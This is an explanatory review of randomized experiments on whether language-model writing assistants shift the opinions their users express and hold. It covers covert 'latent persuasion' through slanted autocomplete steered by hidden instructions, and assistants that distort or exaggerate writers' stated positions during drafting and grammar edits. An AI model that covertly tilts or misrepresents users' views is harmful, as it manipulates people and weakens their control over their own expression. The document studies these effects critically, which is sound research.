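# Measuring whether writing assistants shift the opinions of their users

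## What would it mean for a writing assistant to change someone's opinion?

A writing assistant is software that uses a language model to suggest, draft or rewrite text for a person. Email programs, word processors and chatbots all include such assistants, and people use them to express opinions as well as to write routine messages. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which people write about a public issue with an assistant biased toward one side, then answer questions about their own views. Their answers tend to move toward the assistant's side. How much that finding matters depends on what counts as a change of opinion, and it is easy to confuse several different things under that term.

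Suppose a parent wants to join an online discussion about whether schools should use standardized tests, one of the topics Mor Naaman's group at Cornell Tech gave its participants (*Sneaky*, Science News Explores). The parent types "I think standardized tests" and pauses. A second or two later, the words "give every student a fair chance to show what they know" appear in grey after the cursor. The parent can accept them with a key press, accept them and then change "every student" to "some students", or ignore them and keep typing.

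The details of this scene come from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, for which Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built a writing assistant for an experiment on social media. Their software requested a continuation whenever a writer paused for three quarters of a second. About 1.5 seconds after the pause began, the suggestion started to appear letter by letter, at a pace meant to resemble a human co-writer, and it continued until it was at least two sentences long. Writers could accept it one word at a time or ask for a different one.

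### Forms of assistance, and how many people use them

Text that appears at the cursor in this way is called an inline suggestion, or autocomplete. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most common way AI suggestions enter people's writing. It reaches writers early, often before they have decided what they want to say.

Other assistants produce a full draft from notes. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied such assistants with 1,501 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political proposition from 0 to 100, listed reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of their own. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then received one of these (the rating, the bullets or the paragraph) and generated a new paragraph, which the participant could edit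 until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said this was because it expressed their opinion better.

An assistant can also change a writer's argument when it revises a finished draft, even though the writer's position is already on the page. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked language models to revise student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, in one condition correcting only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". After the grammar edit, the reason read "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite claim and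 no longer supports the student's conclusion.

How much the writer supplies affects how closely readers' impressions of the model's paragraph match their impressions of the writer's own. Röttger and colleagues had separate readers score the paragraphs on qualities such as clarity, confidence and extremity of opinion. The scores differed by an average of 10.5 points out of 100 when the model had seen only a numerical rating, and by 10.2 when it had bullet points. The difference fell to 6.0 when the model had the full paragraph and an instruction to improve it, and to 4.8 when the instruction was to rewrite it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reviews earlier work on the length of suggestions, in which paragraph-length suggestions improved quality and productivity but left writers feeling less ownership of the result, while single-sentence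 suggestions did not improve quality.

Estimates of how many people write this way vary with the question. In *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?*, Fuqua and Townsend report a January 2026 survey of 1,144 American adults. About 40% had at some point used AI to write a paragraph or more, and 44% had used it to revise their own text; for each task, 15% did so at least weekly. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 US adult citizens, a similar share regularly used AI to help them write (4% daily, 12% weekly), and 54% never did. Among those who did, 45% had reworded particular sentences with it, 32% had revised whole documents, and 14% had sent out entire AI-written documents unedited. Both surveys probably undercount inline suggestions, because someone who lets an email program finish a sentence may not think of that as using an AI tool.

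ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users worldwide, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and writing is among its leading uses. Writing made up 28.1% of a 2025 sample of messages summarised in *What ChatGPT Users Want*. In some professions, most writing is now assisted. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that the share of papers with such signs in PMC, a large archive of biomedical articles, had reached almost 90% by the end of 2025.

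### How a model comes to favour one side

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Suppose that after "Standardized tests are" a model gives "useful" a probability of 12% and "unfair" 4%. Any single writer may see either word, but across a million writers who pause at that point, "useful" will appear about three times as often.

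This can happen without anyone planning it. The probabilities reflect the text on which a company trained the model and any further training, and Bhat and colleagues point out that even a supposedly neutral assistant has to put forward some framings and examples rather than others. But it's also easy to do on purpose. An opinionated model is one that somebody has instructed or trained to favour one side of an issue. Jakesch and colleagues made theirs by inserting a hidden instruction, before the participant's text, to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. This changed the probabilities by changing the "text so far", without changing the model itself.

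That hidden line was too weak to keep the model from following participants who argued firmly for the other view, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Without such instructions, the model tended to go along with a writer who already had a clear position. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong manipulation because they wanted to learn what influence was possible, and their design can't show how strongly an ordinary product favors one side.

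### Tilted text, expressed opinion and attitude

Suppose the parent mildly opposed standardized tests before opening the page. The assistant's suggestions may tilt in favour of the tests. This tilt is a property of the suggestions alone, so researchers can measure it without any users by collecting suggestions and having people label which side each one supports.

The parent's expressed opinion is the position a reader finds in the post as submitted. To measure expressed opinion, Jakesch and colleagues split their participants' posts into sentences and asked crowd workers whether each sentence presented social media as good for society, bad, both or neither. Where more than one worker labelled a sentence, they agreed 84.1% of the time. A shift in expressed opinion is a difference from what the person would have written alone. Röttger and colleagues could come close to observing this shift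 directly because all their participants had first written a paragraph unaided. With inline suggestions, there is no unaided text, so researchers have to compare groups of people.

An attitude is the position a person reports when asked separately from the writing task. Jakesch and colleagues asked, "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" They waited a while after the writing task before asking, to reduce the risk of a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly.

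Each of these can occur without the others. If the parent ignores every grey sentence and posts what they had planned to post, the assistant's text was tilted but neither the post nor the parent's attitude changed. If the parent is in a hurry and accepts the sentence about a fair chance, the post will seem to support testing, though the parent may be as opposed as ever the next day. The parent might also reject the sentence and post a criticism of testing, but keep thinking about pupils whose ability no teacher had noticed until a test score came back. In that case the parent's attitude would have changed without the assistant having any visible effect on the post.

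An assistant that favours neither side can still shift the opinions its users express. It might make every view sound stronger, so that mild opponents of testing sound fierce and mild supporters sound enthusiastic. Its edits would favour neither side on average, but they would misrepresent almost everyone. Röttger and colleagues observed something similar when readers rated AI-assisted writers as 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, than the same writers in their own words. The writers mostly did not want AI to make their political stances look more extreme. The researchers did not test whether the writers' own attitudes had changed, so this result concerns only expressed opinion. Attitudes can also change without software, because composing a post may lead someone to think an issue through for the first time, so the comparison group in a good experiment has to write something too.

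Which outcome matters depends on the concern. If the concern is public debate, expressed opinion matters even if no writer's mind changes, because other people read the posts. For elections, the attitude the writer holds when voting matters more.

### Persuasion by argument and latent persuasion

In the familiar kind of persuasion, a person changes their mind because of a message that someone else composed for them. Someone who receives a campaign leaflet knows what it is, and can ask who paid for it and what they want. Persuasion by chatbot mostly has the same structure. Bhat and colleagues cite recent studies in which chatbots were very good at persuading people in conversation, including with arguments tailored to the individual on contentious issues. Text written with an assistant's help can persuade its readers in the same way. In a follow-up by Röttger and colleagues, readers found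 AI-assisted writing more persuasive when the AI had distorted it more.

The parent at the keyboard is in an odder position, because they both receive the suggestion and write the post. Jakesch and colleagues introduced the term latent persuasion for influence that works by making some views easier to write than others. They compare it to a nudge, such as a default option on a form, which changes what people choose by making one choice more convenient. A default is visible on the form, but users, regulators and even developers may not know which views a model leans toward. Latent persuasion can also happen without anyone intending it, since a model may lean by accident, and its leaning may differ from one product or topic to the next.

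It also gives a writer less to be suspicious of. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written with an opinionated assistant, using a replay of each session to prompt their memories. The writers had not noticed the assistant's influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text. They did control the text, but that doesn't show whether they would have had the same ideas without the assistant.

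In practice the two kinds of persuasion overlap. "Give every student a fair chance to show what they know" is itself a small argument, and the parent might be convinced to support testing just by reading it, as they might by reading a leaflet. To tell whether co-writing adds anything, an experiment needs some people who read the same arguments and then write without suggestions.

### How an experiment measures a shift

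Nobody can observe what the parent would have thought had the grey text never appeared, but researchers can assign people to groups at random. If chance alone decides who gets the assistant, the groups will on average be alike in everything else, including their prior opinions, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues randomly divided 1,506 participants into a control group that wrote without an assistant, a group that received suggestions favouring social media, and a group that received suggestions criticising it. Comparing the two assisted groups with each other isolates the effect of the slant, whereas comparing either one with the control group also includes the effect of having an assistant at all.

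Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about the groups that were randomly assigned. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a language model. They then sorted those 55 by how much they had used it, and reported that extensive use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. This may well be an effect of the model, but participants chose how much to use it, and people with no strong view on the question may be the most likely to let the model write their essay.

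Attitude questions often use a five-point scale, e.g., from 1 for "strongly oppose" to 5 for "strongly support". To compare results across different scales, researchers convert them to an effect size, usually *d*:

*d* = (average of the assistant group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose the control group averages 3.0 on support for standardized testing, the group with a pro-testing assistant averages 3.3, and the standard deviation is 1.2. The difference of 0.3 points gives *d* = 0.3 ÷ 1.2 = 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If answers followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.25 would mean that a random person from the assistant group gave a more favourable answer than a random person from the control group about 57% of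 the time, where 50% would mean no effect. This figure doesn't show who moved, because the average would be the same whether three people in ten shifted by a full point or everyone shifted by 0.3 points.

Detecting effects of this size also takes many participants. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error around a *d* of 0.25 runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.37, which excludes zero. With 50 in each group, it runs from about −0.14 to 0.64, so the researchers could not tell whether the assistant had moved opinion toward its side, away from it, or not at all.

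## What have randomized co-writing experiments found?

In 2018, some researchers slanted the text suggested by phone keyboards to see how it affected people's restaurant reviews. They mostly measured only what people wrote. A much larger experiment in 2023 also asked participants what they believed about a public issue. Most of the evidence on attitudes comes from that experiment and a 2026 follow-up by many of the same researchers.

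### Restaurants, films and self-introductions

In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos first tested whether ordinary predictive text favours positive or negative wording. They trained a simple language model on Yelp restaurant reviews, using equal numbers at each star rating so that the data would not favour praise. Then they simulated a person retyping real reviews and asked crowd workers to compare the model's suggestions with what the reviewers had written next. The workers judged suggestions at the start of a sentence more positive than the reviewers' words in 164 of 263 comparisons, despite the balanced star ratings. This may be partly because even a one-star review can contain a pleasant phrase like "a friend recommended this to me".

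In an experiment by Arnold and colleagues, 38 people used their own phones to review four places they had visited, two better than average and two worse. The keyboard favoured positive phrases for two of the reviews and negative phrases for the other two. The researchers called these phrases "shortcuts" and stressed that they saved typing, because "suggestion" might have sounded like a hint about what to write. Annotators scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 (none) to 2 (clearly positive). Reviews averaged 1.22 with the positive keyboard and 0.98 with the negative one, a gap about three-quarters the size of the difference associated with one extra star. The amount of negative content did not differ significantly, but the "negative" keyboard still offered more positive phrases than negative ones, so the experiment was a weak test of negative suggestions.

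Participants gave each place a star rating before and after writing their review, which is close to asking about their attitude. Ratings rose by 0.27 stars after a review written with the positive keyboard and by 0.1 stars after one written with the negative keyboard, a difference that chance could easily produce. The earliest test of whether slanted suggestions change opinions as well as text therefore found no clear effect on opinions. With 38 participants, it could have missed a modest one. Participants were also rating meals they remembered eating, and those opinions are probably harder to change than views on a policy they have seldom thought about.

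Bhat, Agashe and Joshi (2021), in *How do people interact with biased text prediction models while writing?*, watched six people write film reviews with suggestions from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers had fine-tuned separate versions on positive and negative reviews (fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of text). Participants accepted a phrase if it was "more or less" what they had wanted to write, and often deleted it later. Most could tell which way the suggestions leaned. Other readers guessed each writer's star rating from the review alone, and every guess was within a point of the true rating, so the slant had not visibly distorted the verdicts. The researchers presented the work as a pilot, and six people are too few to measure an effect.

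Suggestions can change the topics people write about as well as the sentiment they express. Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, recruited 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a hospitality website, and analysed 192 of the texts. Each participant wrote with one of three versions of GPT-2, fine-tuned on sentences from Airbnb hosts' profiles to favour hobbies, work or hospitality. People with the hobby-leaning assistant wrote an average of 19.6 words about their interests, compared with 10.2 and 7.3 in the other groups. People with the work-leaning assistant averaged 14.3 words about work and education, compared with about six for the others. The gap was smaller for hospitality, which nearly everyone wrote about anyway.

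The two people who sorted the sentences into topics knew which assistant each participant had used. This may have inflated the differences a little, though a sentence about someone's job is hard to misread. A more basic limit is that Poddar and colleagues did not ask participants how they saw themselves afterwards. A person who wrote twice as much as usual about hobbies may have written less about other topics only because they had less room.

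### The 2023 experiment on social media

Jakesch and colleagues took their question, "Is social media good for society?", from ProCon.org, a website for research on controversial issues. They wanted a topic of some political importance on which people had mixed views that were not yet firmly held. Each participant saw a mock Reddit discussion and had to reply to a post in at least five sentences. The participants were American adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. Six in ten leaned liberal. On average they spent just under six minutes on the task and earned $1.50.

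Of the 1,506 participants, 507 wrote with no assistant, 508 with one that favoured social media, and 491 with one that opposed it. The suggestions came from GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model. It was steered by the two hidden instructions described earlier, a prefix before all the participant's text and an infix just before the latest sentence. The team also tried fine-tuning, but those models did not consistently take the intended side. Because the hidden instructions worked better than fine-tuning, anyone running such a product could slant it at almost no cost.

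To check how slanted the suggestions were, the researchers had the 500 judges who labelled the posts sentence by sentence also label a sample of the assistant's suggestions. When the assistant had suggested a full sentence, the judges found the intended view 86% of the time and a balanced view 8% of the time. When the participant had started the sentence and the model only finished it, those shares were 62% and 19%. This makes sense, because a sentence that opens with "My teenage daughter became anxious when" is hard to finish with praise. People who tended to start their own sentences therefore received less slanted suggestions.

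#### Effects on the posts

The posts contained 9,223 sentences. The control group, which wrote without an assistant, was slightly critical of social media. Of its sentences, 38% argued that social media was bad for society, 28% argued that it was good, and most of the rest argued both. Jakesch and colleagues report that participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad.

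"Twice as likely" may overstate the effect, because the figures come from a logistic regression, which normally yields ratios of odds rather than of percentages. If these are odds ratios, doubling the odds would raise the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%, not 56%. The team also scored each sentence from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), which avoids this problem. On that scale, each assisted group differed from the control group by about 0.29 (*d* = 0.5). That is a medium effect by the rule of thumb given earlier, although the researchers call it large.

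Participants wrote most of the text themselves, although some simply pressed the tab key to finish quickly. They wrote 63% of sentences without accepting anything from the model, and another 25% mixed their words with the model's. Only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the model. About one participant in four accepted no suggestions, while for one in ten the model wrote more than three-quarters of the post. Participants accepted more suggestions when the assistant favored the view they probably already held.

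The gap from the control group was larger among participants who wrote quickly. It was 0.38 on the −1 to 1 scale for those who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 (*d* = 0.34) for those who took four to six minutes. The slower writers had plenty of time to write five sentences themselves, but their posts still leaned towards the assistant's view. The comparison between fast and slow writers is weaker evidence than the main comparison because participants were not assigned to write quickly or slowly. Accepting suggestions saves time, so the fastest group would include many of the people who accepted the most.

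The slant appeared from the first sentence onwards. People in the control group usually opened with a couple of positive remarks and then turned critical. Those with the critical assistant followed the same pattern but started less positive and ended more negative. Their posts kept the usual structure, and a reader would probably have seen nothing odd in them.

#### Effects on attitudes

In the survey after the writing task, 35% of the control group said that social media is good for society, 33% said it is not, and the rest were undecided. Among people who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said it is good. The difference across all the answers was *d* = 0.22. The critical assistant moved answers in the other direction by a similar amount, *d* = 0.19.

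With about 500 people per group, the margin of error puts the effect between roughly 0.10 and 0.34, around an estimate of 0.22. The effect is very unlikely to be zero, but it could be about 50% smaller or larger than estimated. The two assisted groups moved in opposite directions and ended up about 0.4 apart. Because both groups used an assistant, that gap reflects only the difference in slant.

Participants' attitudes shifted less than half as much as the opinions in their posts. Many participants may have expressed the assistant's view in their text without adopting it. But judges scored the posts sentence by sentence, while participants reported their attitude in a single answer, so the two measures might not respond equally to the same change of mind.

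Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to stick to it. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions alike on average, but the remembered opinions differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on which assistant people had used. Some participants had probably adjusted their memory to fit their new view. The main result doesn't depend on these memories, but the comparisons between participants who agreed and disagreed with the assistant do, so those comparisons are only approximate.

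### How few participants noticed

Among participants whose views matched the assistant's, only 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those whose views it contradicted, 30% disagreed, but more than half said the suggestions were balanced. Participants also rated the assistant's knowledge highly, with 84% of the first group saying it had expertise and only 15% of the second saying it did not.

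Only about a third of the participants whose views matched the assistant's suggestions said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. Among those whose views conflicted with the suggestions, only about one in five said so, even though they had more reason to worry about being influenced.

These questions are imprecise, though. "Balanced and reasonable" combines two judgements, and a person might well find one-sided sentences reasonable but not balanced. Someone who took one idea from the assistant might still say they had not been "inspired or changed". The percentages probably overstate how many people would have missed the slant if asked about it directly.

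Interviews give a better sense of how people missed the assistant's influence. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues describe one participant who planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions. Watching the replay, this participant defended them: "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!" The suggestions had brought up fake news, harassment and mental health, which the participant recognised as real problems. Another saw that they had drifted from their original neutral stance, but said they were fine with that because they could always have taken the text back. A few participants did notice the influence, including one who remarked on how positive the suggestions were and concluded that the assistant was "skewed in its agenda".

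Most of the six film reviewers in the 2021 study noticed the bias, perhaps because they already knew whether they had liked the film. Writers can easily tell that a suggestion is wrong when it praises a film they disliked, but it is harder to notice that a list of true statements about social media gives only one side.

### The 2026 follow-up on five issues

The 2023 experiment covered one topic. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that the team repeated it on a different topic and again found that the assistant swayed participants. A fuller test came in March 2026, when Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell, and five colleagues published *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* in Science Advances. Dolan (2026) describes two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly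 change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardized tests. One group had no help. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing alone. Everyone then answered questions about their views, with the one on testing placed among unrelated topics. Attitudes shifted less in the group that read the list than in the group that saw suggestions.

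The people who had written with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* says that 3 meant not sure, so the average shift was almost half the distance between being unsure and leaning one way. Neither account gives the standard deviation needed to convert this to *d*. If it was about 1.2, as in the earlier worked example, half a point would be a *d* of around 0.4, roughly double the effect in the social media experiment.

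The increase may not be due to the better model, because the topic, the length of the suggestions and the question's wording also changed. People may also have firmer opinions about social media, which they use every day, than about school testing. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that varied only the model.

#### People who accepted nothing

Roughly 30% of the participants who saw suggestions did not accept a single word, and Dolan reports that the shift occurred among them too. If so, they resemble the parent in the earlier example, who rejects the grey sentence but keeps thinking about it. A company that tracked only accepted suggestions would miss the shift among these people.

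Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", and Science News also says "including". The average attitude could shift with these participants included even if they shifted less than everyone else, and neither article gives a separate figure for them. Because they chose not to accept any suggestions, random assignment also doesn't guarantee that they resemble the control group.

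That second problem may have hidden part of the effect. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, participants who accepted none would have been less keen on testing than average from the start, and comparing them with the whole control group would make their shift look smaller than it was. But they may have differed in some other way, such as being more confident writers or more interested in education.

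#### Opinions measured weeks in advance

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues supplied the missing baseline by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, early enough that participants were unlikely to feel bound by their answers. They could then compare each person's answers before and after the task. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. One participant who typed "In my view" received a continuation, quoted by Science News, arguing that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment of the US Constitution.

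The attitudes of participants who used the assistant again moved towards its side, while the control group's did not change. Telling participants about the bias did not reduce the shift. About three-quarters of users called the assistant's suggestions reasonable and balanced, much as in 2023, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking.

This experiment is the best evidence so far that the effect isn't limited to social media or school testing, but it's weaker evidence about any one of its four issues. If its 1,097 participants were divided evenly, each issue had about 270, and each of those groups included people without an assistant and people who had received different warnings. The experiment might not detect a difference between issues even if the effect on fracking were twice the effect on the death penalty.

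From the published descriptions, the assistant seems to have taken only one side of each issue. In the testing experiment, every participant who got suggestions got favourable ones, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the slant from the general effect of having help. The second experiment partly reduces this problem because the suggestions leaned left on some issues and right on others. A general effect of having help would have had to shift opinions in the direction the researchers chose for each issue, which seems unlikely.

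### One group of authors

Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman co-wrote both the 2023 paper and the 2026 paper, which has six authors. Jakesch and Naaman also co-wrote the self-introduction study, and Bhat led the film-review pilot. Three of the four wrote *Reactive Writers* with Marianne Aubin Le Quéré. Its larger analysis uses logs from 1,291 of the original social media sessions, so it examines the same participants more closely but does not retest whether attitudes change.

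Nearly all the direct evidence that a covertly slanted writing assistant changes attitudes comes from one group of collaborators. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat et al., April 2026) cites only two works for the claim that biased assistants shift personal attitudes, and one is the 2023 experiment. An independent replication may exist, but the standard account does not include it.

This is not a reason to think the results are wrong. The samples were large, the 2026 experiments used newer models and fresh topics, and Jakesch and colleagues put their data, materials and analysis code online. But a team tends to carry its habits from one study to the next. If something about the way this group builds its editor or words its questions exaggerates the effect, repeating the experiment the same way would repeat the exaggeration. A successful replication by a skeptical team using its own software would be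 more convincing than a third success by the original team.

### What other teams have found

Other researchers have run partly similar experiments, with mixed results. The University of Chicago's *Who Gets Hired, Paid, and Liked* describes one by Mina Lee, Alicia Liu and Xuechunzi Bai, in which 672 people read two closely matched résumés for a financial analyst job, one from "Jennifer" and one from "John". The participants then wrote an evaluation of each candidate from memory, while an autocomplete assistant suggested short phrases. The phrases for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, some participants saw phrases about competence, such as "analytical and logical approach", others saw phrases about warmth, such as "warm and friendly", and a control group saw neutral ones.

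Evaluators who saw neutral or warm phrases then recommended a significantly lower salary for Jennifer than for John. Among those who saw the competence phrases, the gap largely disappeared. They also rated Jennifer as more competent and were more likely to trust her to lead a difficult project, but were less likely to say they would enjoy working with her. Evaluators gave these ratings after they had finished writing, so the experiment, run by a separate team, showed that slanted suggestions had changed their judgement as well as what they wrote.

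Evaluating Jennifer is different from giving an opinion on the death penalty, however. The evaluators had only just read about her and could no longer see her résumé, so a phrase like "confidence in financial math" could have filled in for something they had forgotten. People writing about social media already know what it is and don't need an assistant to remind them. The Chicago experiment therefore supports the general idea that suggestions can shape a later judgement, but it provides little evidence of how far they can move an opinion that someone already holds.

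Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan measured policy attitudes directly in two preregistered experiments (the hypotheses and analysis plan were filed in advance), reported in *The As-If Machine*. Their system asked about a participant's life and then helped them write a story in which a policy problem affected them personally. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story had the participant wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894 people, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. The system offered inline suggestions, as in the Cornell experiments, but its purpose was much more open. Participants knew they were writing about a harmful event, and the system wasn't presented as a neutral typing aid.

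One comparison group used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. People who wrote the satellite story became more supportive of spending on satellite security than this group did, by 0.67 standard deviations. For science funding, the difference was 0.10 and not statistically significant. A second comparison group read a story by an expert on the same policy. Co-writing increased support more than reading did, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and 0.16 for science funding.

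The science funding result is the closest to a null result for attitudes in a large co-writing experiment. It doesn't contradict the Cornell findings, because its margin of error runs from −0.05 to 0.24, which includes the 0.22 effect from the social media experiment. The control groups also differed. The Cornell control group wrote about the same issue as the other participants, while the writers in the Michigan control group thought about celebrities. The 0.67 result for satellites therefore includes whatever a person would gain just from thinking about satellites for six minutes.

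Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected the larger shift on satellite security because it divides people less than science funding does. They also found that science funding attitudes shifted by 0.21 standard deviations among participants who knew little about the issue and hardly at all among the rest. If this pattern holds generally, an assistant would have the most influence on subjects its users have never considered. The social media result fits this pattern poorly, however, because few subjects are more familiar. Some of the difference between the two topics may also come from the attitude questions, which the researchers changed between experiments from two items to seven sliders that left more room for answers to rise.

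#### Chatbots, full drafts and other languages

Experiments with chatbots are far more numerous, but most of them don't test co-writing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their attitude to a political issue on a 0–100 scale, either talked with a model or read a message it had written, and immediately rated the issue again. The consent form had told them that they might talk with an AI model. The study tested persuasion by argument, so its results can't show what happens when a model's sentence appears in the middle of a user's own writing.

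Evidence is missing on whether assistants that write a complete draft shift their users' attitudes. Röttger and colleagues drew their topics from a pool of 100 British political propositions, on subjects from healthcare to civil liberties, a far broader range than in any of the inline experiments. Their participants were fairly sure of their opinions, with a median confidence of 74 out of 100, but the researchers did not test whether those opinions changed. The effect is hard to predict. A full draft gives the user a longer and more polished argument to read than an inline suggestion does, but the user has usually settled on a position before asking for the draft, and may barely think about the issue while the software writes.

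Participants in the co-writing experiments described here all wrote in English, including the six film reviewers, none of whom were native speakers. Some research has examined autocomplete in other languages. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) used gender-biased Spanish statements from Google's search suggestions, such as one that men suppress their feelings, to test whether people agree more or less when told that the statements may come from AI. Its participants only read the statements, so the study doesn't show whether a slanted assistant would influence someone writing in Spanish.

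In the table, "attitude" refers to answers that participants gave separately from the writing task, and "SD" stands for standard deviations.

| Study | Design | Model | Issue | Sample | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues (2018) | Each person wrote with both positive and negative phone suggestions | Simple model trained on Yelp reviews | Restaurants | 38 | Text: 1.22 vs 0.98 on a 0–2 scale of positive content. Star ratings: no significant effect |
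| Bhat and colleagues (2021) | Pilot with positive, negative or neutral suggestions | GPT-2 | Films | 6 | Too small to estimate |
| Poddar and colleagues (2023) | Three assistants, each favouring one topic | GPT-2 | Self-introductions | 192 analysed | Text: 19.6 words on hobbies vs 10.2 and 7.3. Attitude not measured |
| Jakesch and colleagues (2023) | Favourable, critical or no assistant | GPT-3 | Social media | 1,506 | Text: *d* ≈ 0.5. Attitude: *d* = 0.22 (favourable), 0.19 (critical) |
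| Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), first experiment, from Dolan | Favourable assistant, fixed list of arguments, or no help | GPT-3.5 | Standardized testing | 1,485 | Attitude: nearly half a point on a 1–5 scale |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), second experiment, from Dolan | Slanted or no assistant, with opinions measured weeks earlier | GPT-4 | Death penalty, felon voting, genetically modified organisms, fracking | 1,097 | Attitude: moved towards the assistant, with no shift in the control group |
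| Lee, Liu and Bai, from University of Chicago (2026) | Competence, warmth or neutral phrases about one candidate | Autocomplete assistant | Hiring | 672 | Later judgement: salary gap largely gone with competence phrases |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues (2026), first experiment | Co-written personal story vs unrelated co-writing or an expert's story | Four linked language-model agents | Science funding | 1,007 | Attitude: 0.10 SD vs unrelated co-writing (not significant), 0.16 SD vs expert's story |
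| Ashkinaze and colleagues (2026), second experiment | Same as the first | Same as the first | Satellite security | 894 | Attitude: 0.67 SD vs unrelated co-writing, 0.54 SD vs expert's story |
| Röttger and colleagues (2026) | Full AI paragraph, which the writer could edit | Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT | 100 UK political propositions | 1,501 writers | Text: writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme out of 100. Attitude change not measured |

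## How can influence through co-writing be told apart from persuasion by argument?

A participant who ends up closer to the assistant's position may have read a good argument and agreed with it. Writers are unlikely to describe it that way. In Waldron's account, Mor Naaman said co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", because it feels like expressing one's own thoughts with some help. But how an experience feels is weak evidence of how it works. A company could estimate an assistant's influence by giving its suggestions to people to read if the arguments account for all of it, but this test would miss any influence that comes from writing with the assistant.

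### Rival explanations

The parent from the earlier example might see a suggestion about pupils whose ability went unnoticed until they took a test. The parent may never have thought of this, and may support testing a little more as a result. Jakesch and colleagues accept that new information may explain some of the shift in their social media experiment, but they doubt that it explains everything. This is partly because posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas people usually come round to an argument gradually, and partly because most participants did not notice the slant. Neither reason is strong, because a suggestion can appear before the writer has finished the first sentence, and a one-sided article can convince readers who never notice its slant.

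Writers may also defer to the assistant because it sounds like an expert. One person whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed thought it used the vocabulary of somebody "learned or knowledgeable in the topic", and had started believing it for that reason. Jakesch and colleagues consider whether people treat software as a social partner and go along with it to be agreeable. Their participants' comments showed no sense of obligation to the assistant, and the experiment had presented it as a tool.

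Other explanations depend on what the writer does. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without firm attitudes infer them from their own behaviour. By this account, the parent sees their own name on a paragraph praising standardized tests and concludes that they must be fairly keen on tests.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance involves discomfort instead of inference. As *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarises it, people feel bad when they notice a conflict between related thoughts, which motivates them to remove it. A parent who opposes testing but has just defended it can do this by opposing it less. The classic evidence is a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, in which people paid a small sum to say something they didn't believe changed their attitudes more than people paid a larger sum. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, part of a teaching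 resource on research methods, describes this result as counter-intuitive. On Festinger's account, the larger sum gave people a good enough excuse for saying something they didn't believe. A co-writer has hardly any excuse, since they could have deleted the sentence.

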